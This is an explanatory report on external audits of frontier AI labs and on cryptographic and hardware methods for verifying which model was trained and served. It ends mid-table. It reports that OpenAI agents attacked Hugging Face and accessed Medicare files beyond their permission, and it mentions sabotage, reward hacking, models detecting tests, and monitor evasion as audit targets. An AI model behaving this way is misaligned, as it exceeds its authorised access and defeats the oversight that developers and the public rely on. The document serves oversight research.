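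Auditors at the two lower levels can therefore find mistakes and sloppiness but have little chance of catching deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, partly because the necessary cryptographic and hardware tools were not ready. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year with enough investment, but they marked both dates as uncertain.

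### What a reviewer can find with limited access

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk (the risk that a model secretly works against its developer) among the first level 1 audits. Much of the evidence was already in the public version of Anthropic's report. METR lists capability tests, a trial alignment audit, the observed behaviour of released models and information about safeguards. METR acknowledged that a developer trying to game such a review could probably have succeeded.

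A later review shows that an outside evaluator can still criticize a developer publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked an early but substantial speed-up of AI research.

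METR could find these faults by reading the argument carefully. But to check whether a company had left out embarrassing survey answers, a reviewer would need the full set and some assurance that it was complete.

There are also few people who can do this work. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had about 15 to 20. If those figures still held in October, the six people METR sent to Anthropic were between 12 and 29 percent of its staff.

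The shortage affects the choice between private and public auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with new models. They also don't want one institution to have all the power over AI oversight. But by their own figures, the UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, more than METR and Apollo combined, so a government that pays for expertise can evidently get some. The argument about hiring is more persuasive for the United States, where the equivalent body had far fewer resources.

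### METR's team at Anthropic

The six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff can otherwise share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

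Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. To prevent leaks, the six evaluators also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see their work. As a result, an evaluator who finds something puzzling cannot show it to METR colleagues outside the team, who may be better placed to explain it.

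METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's permission. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may publicly state whether it thinks a redaction was justified, if it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, if Anthropic cut a paragraph about a failed safeguard, saying it described the architecture, METR could tell readers that the cut had removed important evidence.

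METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier scheme. Middle-tier evaluators receive less information but can also publish without approval. Bottom-tier evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the bottom tier for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Infobae reports that Anthropic lists freedom to publish among four conditions for evaluating frontier models, so SecureBio's review falls short of Anthropic's own standard. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

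Even the better terms took some negotiation. That same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. He points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures that regulators have refined over decades, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Six people cannot audit the whole company, but they could check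 a few important claims thoroughly if they are free to choose which ones. The bigger difference is that a bank cannot choose which regulator examines it or ask the examiners to leave.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

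Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the narrower job of judging how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI. Apollo's terms come partly from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

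| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, data, training results and model checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
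| Staff interviews | Staff can share information as with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Only staff whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Only researchers whom OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in narrow, predefined categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
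| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, with limits on what staff tell Apollo | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run, and will see model checkpoints, training records and the output of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a separate assessment of the monitors.

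Goodfire's work is harder to describe as an audit. The company makes tools for examining what happens inside a model, and it will use them to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not treat it as an independent check.

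Transluce's agreement lets it test at least one internal-only model but publish results only on released ones. This restriction matters for internal deployment because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If Transluce found similar tendencies in another unreleased model, it could not publish the result. It would give the unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act. Outsiders would have to rely on the committee, much as they now rely on the company.

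### Employee-like access

On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access" to its internal systems. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she argued that employees help an assessor find blind spots. An employee on OpenAI's safety team could read a heated discussion about a release and then message the engineer who had objected to it, but an assessor without Slack access might never learn of the discussion.

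Apollo's terms make it hard for an employee to raise a concern discreetly. If someone OpenAI has not approved approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

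There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, since one engineer's recollection may be wrong and a false accusation in an official report would be unfair. The rule does little harm when the engineer describes something that leaves a record, such as a monitor that was off for a week, because Apollo could ask for the logs. It does more harm when she says her manager told her to stop raising an alarm, because no log would show that and OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it.

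OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The point about standards is only partly right. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. AEF-1 does not settle every question about working inside a company, but METR had made specific proposals a month before OpenAI's announcement, including private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. METR also thought that outside experimenters should ideally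 have the kind of access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would have. OpenAI therefore had a model to follow, and its rival Anthropic had already accepted much of it.

Security justifies some limits on assessors better than others. OpenAI has good reason to vet people who will see unreleased models, and Anthropic withholds its architecture for similar reasons. But a company could protect its secrets by redacting a report afterwards, without knowing which employees spoke to the assessors.

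Mother Jones concludes from these limits that the assessment is not truly independent. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors themselves disclosed most of the terms it criticises. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to hire them, but he concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. He seems clearly right about the pledge. Whether the pilots are a first step towards it or a substitute for it will depend on what OpenAI agrees to next. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

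In the meantime, Transluce will publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. That list may be as useful as the findings. If OpenAI approved nearly every request, the narrow terms would matter less than they appear to. If it refused to show a particular set of transcripts, the next assessor would know to look there.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic appears closest to level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' audit levels, with some of the freedom of level 3. It falls well short of level 3 because it excludes the architecture and lets Anthropic choose its evaluator. The Apollo pilot is as long as a level 2 audit, but its restrictions on staff fit that level poorly. Transluce's six weeks are typical of level 1, although it will see more internal evidence than most level 1 reviewers. None of these teams could rule out deliberate deception.

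### The White House Accord

According to ITPro, OpenAI wrote that its pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Anthropic has also signed the Accord. The Associated Press reported in September that the text covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, so a signatory that never hired an auditor would face no penalty under it.

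Whether the pilots fulfil the Accord depends on what "independent" means. OpenAI chose the four organisations, can reject individual members of Transluce's team and decides whether Transluce gets any further access. A company could call such an assessor independent because it is a separate organisation that controls its own report. A stricter reader would object that an assessor is not independent if the company being assessed can decide who does the assessment and what they can access.

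Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board. How much of a safeguard this is depends on whether the committee is willing to overrule the company's executives.

### Who chooses and who pays

Auditors in other industries have often depended on the companies they inspect. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Their proposed safeguards include banning lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and requiring waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want auditors to avoid relying on one client for much of their income, which rules in other fields limit to 10 or 15 percent of annual fees. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers to audit, a specialist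 firm could exceed that limit with its first contract.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes only the crudest incentive to favor the company, because the auditor still wants next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues want research into other ways of paying auditors, such as a levy on the industry, a fund run by a regulator, or payment by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't recommend one because there is little evidence on which works best, but they call for progress by the end of 2026.

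Transluce has avoided the problem of fees by refusing payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing, equipment and workspace. But the hope of further access can also influence an evaluator, as METR's investigators admitted after the Hugging Face attack. Experts quoted by CNA also worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose the reviewers.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when inspected firms stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required plants with a high potential to pollute to commission regular environmental audits, and each plant hired its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

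The trial covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose its own. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

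Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were reporting what their clients wanted. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant.

The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and much of the reduction came from the worst polluters. If pollution followed a bell curve, a cut of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58 percent of plants under the old system. The state achieved this modest improvement without tightening any pollution limits.

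The trial is limited as evidence about payment because the new system changed four things at once: who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor earned and whether anyone checked the work. The trial shows that the package worked, but not how much of the effect came from taking the choice away from the plant.

### From smokestacks to models

The repeated readings are probably the easiest part to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an AI auditor's tests. If the auditor had invented *k* results, the chance of repeating at least one of them would be about 1 − 0.8 to the power *k*, which is 67 percent for five invented results and 89 percent for ten. The same calculation works for a developer's own tests, and level 2 auditors would already reproduce a sample of those.

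An engineer who repeats a smoke reading uses an agreed instrument and compares the result with a legal limit. AI auditors have no such limit for deception or sabotage, and two competent teams can get different results because one wrote better prompts. A mismatch between their results would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty than a mismatch between two smoke readings. A second team repeating an audit would also need the same confidential access as the first, so the developer would have to vet more people and accept a higher risk of leaks.

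The auditors' motives may also differ. Those in Gujarat were competing for low-paid routine work from firms that wanted a clean report. METR, Apollo and Transluce exist largely because their staff worry about AI, and METR has already published criticism of a company that it depends on for access. They are unlikely to invent results to please a client, but they might more plausibly accept a narrow scope to keep a relationship going or soften a sentence in the final draft. Having someone other than the company choose the auditor would reduce that bias, but probably by less than 80 percent. AI auditors will become more like those in Gujarat if audits turn into routine business, which may happen once Illinois requires them.

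Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could penalize them over an accurate pollution reading, which gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up. When METR found Anthropic's risk report inadequate, no authority had to act. Better auditors might make reports about AI more accurate, but developers might not change what they do unless a regulator or a customer acts on the reports.

Assigning auditors by lottery would also be harder in AI because there are so few of them. Gujarat had enough qualified firms to assign them at random among hundreds of plants. An AI regulator would have only a few organisations to choose from, some of which specialise in a single risk, so a lottery could send a biosecurity group to audit a company's monitoring software. Many individual experts hold shares in the developers or used to work for them. The regulator could instead choose a suitable auditor itself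 and pay it from a levy on all developers. A company could then no longer end an audit it disliked by declining to renew the contract.

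## Proving which model was trained and which is running

METR can study Anthropic's models from inside the company, but the public cannot confirm that the model METR studied is the one answering questions today. A hospital that chose a chatbot because its model passed a safety test has the same problem, since the developer could replace the model a month later without changing the name on the screen.

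Engineers are trying to settle such questions without relying on the company's word. An outsider may want to check four claims:

- The training run used as much computing power as the developer declared. Several laws apply only above 10²⁶ operations.
- The developer trained on the data it described.
- That run produced these weights.
- Users reach the same model that evaluators tested.

Methods for checking the last claim are the most advanced, and providers have a financial reason to cheat on it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without changing the model's name, such as sending some requests to a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, shortening the context or cutting the model's reasoning. If the provider does any of these only occasionally, a customer can hardly notice from the text.

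### Fingerprints for weights and data

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one weight in a model file changes about half the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a good modern function, so the hash can be used to identify the file. A developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the weights, and can't later pass off a different file as the original.

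A hash shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 gives a completely different hash, even if the model's answers barely change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A mismatched hash would be an easy trigger for expiry, but someone would still have to decide whether the new version needs a new audit.

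Developers can fingerprint training data with a Merkle tree, which lets them reveal the data piece by piece. They hash every document, then hash those hashes in pairs until only one, the top hash, remains. To show that one document belongs to a collection of a billion, the developer hands over the document and about 30 hashes (roughly a kilobyte), and the checker recomputes the top hash. If a developer had published the top hash before training, a regulator could later test the developer's data summary against individual documents. The hash alone would not show that the developer trained on the whole collection, or on nothing else.

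### Attestation step by step

A company could publish the hash of one model and run another. Attestation is meant to prevent this by using hardware that identifies the software running on it.

1. The developer hashes the weights and the code that will run them, and publishes both hashes.
2. It loads the weights and code into a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it.
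3. The hardware hashes what it has loaded and signs the result with a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The outsider checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the signed hashes with the published ones.

Two additions to the signed message prevent simple tricks. The first is a fresh random number from the outsider, which stops the operator from replaying an old attestation. The second is the enclave's own encryption key, which the outsider uses to encrypt the prompt. Without that key, the operator could show a genuine attestation from one machine and answer from another.

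| Step | What the outsider must still trust |
|---|---|
| Publish hashes | That someone competent has inspected the code behind them |
| Load the enclave | That nobody has broken its isolation, for example by tampering with the machine |
| Sign | That the chip maker designed the chip honestly and kept its signing keys safe |
| Compare | That everyone sees the same list of hashes, and that the outsider's own device compares them correctly |

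Researchers have broken enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks through side channels (clues such as timing that leak secrets) and through memory aliasing, in which two addresses lead to the same physical memory and an attacker can use one to alter data protected at the other. If the signed hashes include the firmware and base software, outsiders can refuse versions with known flaws. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced training, still calls hardware attestation "an important but incomplete trust boundary".

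Whether it is reasonable to trust the chip maker depends on who is checking. A hospital may sensibly trust the chip maker more than it trusts the developer, since the chip maker has less reason to hide which chatbot answered. China would have much less reason to accept an American chip's signature as proof that an American company had kept to a treaty.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for an auditor and a developer who do not trust each other. The developer fears that the auditor will copy its weights, and the auditor fears that the developer will train on the test questions. Both encrypt their files and send them to an enclave, which runs the test and releases only the overall result. The enclave signs that result together with the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and adds the record to a public log.

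When someone later sends a prompt, another enclave loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. The enclave then signs a message linking the model, its test result, the prompt and the reply. A patient's lawyer could use that message to show which audited model gave a particular answer.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 for an uncompressed version on a graphics processor (GPU). At those speeds, a 500-word answer would take about six minutes instead of three seconds. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, against $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable GPUs to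 bring the overhead down to perhaps five times.

The compressed model also scored lower on a general-knowledge test, at 51.4 percent against 58.9 percent for the uncompressed one. An enclave can do the compression itself and sign the hashes of both versions, which proves that one came from the other but not that they behave alike. An audit of the compressed version is therefore weaker evidence about the uncompressed one.

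Users of the prototype have to trust Amazon, which supplies both the protected hardware and the cloud. The developer could repeat the audit on hardware from several makers and let each outsider choose which signature to trust. But every extra enclave would hold a copy of the weights, so a flaw in any enclave could leak the model.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses attestation in a consumer service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or other device. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists its five requirements. The servers must not keep users' data, technical means must enforce the guarantees, staff must have no special access, attackers must not be able to single out one user, and outsiders must be able to check the software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules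 out staff access even during a serious outage.

Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise that a user's device will check each server and send data only if the server attests that it is running publicly listed software. Apple records each release in a log that allows additions but no deletions, so it cannot quietly switch to an unlisted version. Techstrong IT reports that researchers can download the releases and run them on a virtual machine with demonstration models. Apple has also released the source code of some components.

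An outsider can therefore check much about the software that handles a request. But the system's five requirements are mainly about privacy, and none links the model to a safety test. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) adds that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the keys. Apple designed the original servers' chips, wrote their software and controlled the signatures, so a dishonest Apple could in principle certify a fake server.

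In 2026 Apple extended the system to other companies' data centres for the first time. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes new workloads on Google Cloud. Google Cloud says the service uses protected hardware from Intel and Nvidia, and Google's own Titan security chip. InfoQ (2026) described the rollout as a preview, with an updated security guide due later in the year.

That arrangement is closer to that of a frontier developer renting Nvidia chips from a cloud company. Apple should find it harder to forge an attestation alone if Intel's and Nvidia's keys are also involved, but a serious flaw in either company's hardware could undermine the whole system. Song notes that attestation designed for particular GPUs does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which is a further obstacle for developers that use them.

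### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. After each reply, it generates a proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor.

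The checker can do this without repeating the whole computation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*. The checker picks a random column of numbers *r* and tests whether

*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*

If each table has 10,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method of multiplying them takes a trillion multiplications, while the test takes 300 million. With arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, an incorrect *C* passes the test with a probability of at most 1/*p*. For a prime near two billion, passing one test is strong evidence that *C* is correct. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of this idea and also cover the steps between the multiplications.

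The checker does little work because the provider does much more. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that in 2024 a system called zkLLM could prove answers from models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives zkLLM's time for a 7-billion-parameter model as 388 seconds.

Anthropic published a much faster prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one GPU handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and a processor can check it in 17 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove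 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

FlashProve still needs 70 to 95 times the GPU time that ordinary software takes to process the same text. A provider could reduce the extra computation by proving only a sample of its replies. If customers demanded proofs for a random 1 percent, the proofs would add roughly 70 to 95 percent to the GPU time ordinarily needed for all replies. The provider must not know in advance which replies customers will choose. If it had used a cheaper model for a tenth of its replies and customers picked 30 at random, it would have about a 4 percent chance (0.9 to the power 30) of escaping detection.

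The prototype has limits that matter more than speed. Infobae reports that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations, and hides the model's weights but not its architecture. The prototype also proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers and always chooses the highest-scoring next token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result.

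As a result, an honest provider can fail the strict test. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. Solberg cites one set of texts in which 6.8 percent of tokens did not match. At that rate, only about 3 percent of 50-token replies would match throughout if mismatches were independent. FlashProve also offers a looser test that accepts some deviations, but this gives a provider more room to cheat. The alternative is to serve customers the whole-number version.

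Solberg's own system, Sable, takes the second route. It proves entire replies, including random choices between tokens, from models of up to about 32 billion parameters. A 4,096-token proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. That test used Qwen2.5-32B, whose whole-number version was 8.3 percent worse than the original on perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. Sable therefore suits auditors of models whose weights are already public, but would be a poor choice for Claude or ChatGPT.

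Song has tried to verify answers computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic by checking random parts of the computation. This would not require a special version of the model, but at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every response and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more computation. The preprint's main full demonstration took 450 seconds on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

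### Cheaper tests of the served model

An auditor who holds a trusted copy of the weights can use much lighter methods. In *TOPLOC*, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. The auditor runs the same text through its own copy and checks the result against the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. MATS, a research training programme, lists a related method that almost perfectly detected 4-bit compression from two output tokens.

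These methods would suit an embedded evaluator or a regulator with secure access to the weights. A hospital that only has a contract with a software firm could not use them on a closed model.

Outsiders can also look for statistical differences in the text itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that this is hard because a dishonest provider can mix answers from two models, or recognise test questions and send only those to the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes trials of one test on three large public services.

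Honest services also differ from one another because providers choose different system prompts and degrees of randomness. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on such settings shifting all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that look odd for the advertised model at any setting. The method had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9 percent on 26 honest services. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, the method detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 test settings.

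A positive result at those rates would justify further checks but not an accusation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 providers cheat in this way. The test would flag about 35 of them and up to 66 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged providers could be innocent. An auditor must also be able to calculate how likely the advertised model was to write each answer, which is much easier when the model's weights are public.

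### Checking a training run

None of these methods shows how a model was made. To learn that, an outsider needs evidence about the training run, starting with how much computation it used.

The computation used to train a model can be estimated roughly from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Training a model that uses all its parameters on every token takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 42 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training, and a large run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips would take about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

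Suppose the developer declares 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but power bills and chip records show 25,000 chips in heavy use for those 116 days. The developer would have to account for the other 60 percent of the computation, which may have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or serving customers' requests. Chips also vary in how efficiently they run, so this method can expose a large discrepancy but cannot establish whether a run fell just below a legal threshold.

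An inspector can check the data and the resulting weights by repeating part of the run. In Proof-of-Learning, a method from 2021, the developer saves checkpoints (snapshots of the weights during training) and the data used between them. The inspector picks some neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

If 1 percent of 10,000 training segments are false, repeating 300 random segments, or 3 percent of the training, gives about a 95 percent chance of hitting at least one false segment. But if the developer hid forbidden data in a single segment, the same inspection would have only a 3 percent chance of picking it.

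The comparison must allow some mismatch because floating-point results vary between machines, and a forger can exploit this tolerance. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work in which attackers built logs that passed Proof-of-Learning with fewer resources than honest training requires. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a cruder trick, in which the supposed training code overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. An inspector could catch this by reading the code. The same paper suggests that detecting large undeclared computing jobs would also help by limiting the computation available for a forgery.

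*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed that chips occasionally save a signed hash of the piece of the model in their memory. Inspectors could then test whether the declared run would have produced those pieces. The paper estimated that this was one to five years away. It also suggested repeating the training in a data centre both sides trust, since inspectors would otherwise need the developer's data and weights.

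Working demonstrations are much smaller than frontier runs. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) combined quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional repeats of its training. They tested the method on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It can also determine whether a run included particular data. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that automatically signs and hashes training records, but the prototype handles only tables and images.

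Zero-knowledge proofs of training are further from use. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes training as much harder to prove than a single answer because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of 130.6 seconds for a 512-token challenge at the largest model size it covers, 13 billion parameters. At that speed, covering a trillion training tokens one challenge at a time would take about 8,000 years. Many machines could share the work, but the total cost would still be prohibitive.

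### How close the methods are to use

| Method | Largest or most advanced demonstration | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of weights and data | Files of any size | Works now |
| Attestation of cloud software | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Works now, for those who trust the hardware makers |
| Statistical tests of a service | Public commercial services | Works now, with false alarms and misses |
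| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | 400 billion parameters, up to 1,024 tokens | Prototype |
| Attested safety test | 8 billion parameters, compressed | Small models only |
| Partial repeat of training with fingerprints | 2 billion parameters | Small models only |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 13 billion parameters, for a 512-token challenge | Small models only |
| Signed weight records from chips | None | Proposed |
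| Outside check of a whole frontier training run | None | Proposed |

Developers could already adopt the first method with little effort. When Transluce or METR tests a model, the evaluator could hash the weights on the developer's machines and publish the hash with its findings. If the developer later offered attestation, users could check whether they were using a model with the same weights. Until then, the hash would at least stop the developer from claiming that the evaluator had tested a different version.

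### Identity and behaviour

Even a flawless proof of a model's identity does not show that the model behaves well. If a hospital's chatbot tells a patient to take ten times the right dose, an attestation can show that the tested model gave that answer, but the dose is still wrong. A dangerous model can have a valid hash, a complete training record and a correct proof for every reply.

Proof of identity makes a good safety test more useful because it shows that the result applies to the model in service, but it does not show that the test was good. The enclave would still sign the result if the auditor had asked only easy questions, or if the model had detected the test and behaved better than usual.

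The proof also covers only what someone chose to include. A hash of the weights alone would not change if the software firm rewrote its system prompt or connected an out-of-date list of medicines. After a wrong dose, attestation could help investigators rule out a swapped model, but they would still have to find out what instructions the model had received and what information it had used.

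## Checking the rules applied in use and the decisions behind them

Investigators can find out what instructions a model received only if somebody recorded them at the time. The same is true of the filters around a model, an agent's permissions and a company's decision to release a product. To check a developer's promise that "our agents do not enter systems outside their task", an outsider would need records from all five layers of the deployment stack, and no single company is likely to hold them all.

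The promise first needs more precise wording. The OpenAI agent that broke into Medicare's statistics portal had permission to visit the site, but not to read the files it took. So "enter" should mean gaining access that a system's owner has not granted, and each task should come with a written list of the systems the agent may use. An investigator could then compare the list with what the agent did.

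### What a model service should record

According to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, companies that store every prompt and answer have only a transcript, which many of them mistake for an audit trail. In its example, an internal assistant correctly answers an employee's question about executives' pay, using data the employee had no right to see. The transcript would not show which files the assistant opened, whether a permission check ran or whether someone had bypassed it.

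ISACA wants the record to cover who made the request, what data the system used or refused, which safeguards were in force, and which model, configuration and data were active at that moment. For one reply from a hospital's chatbot, it might look like this invented example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and requester | 3 March, 14:07:31, patient account 88213 |
| Model | Release 5.2, with the hash of its weights |
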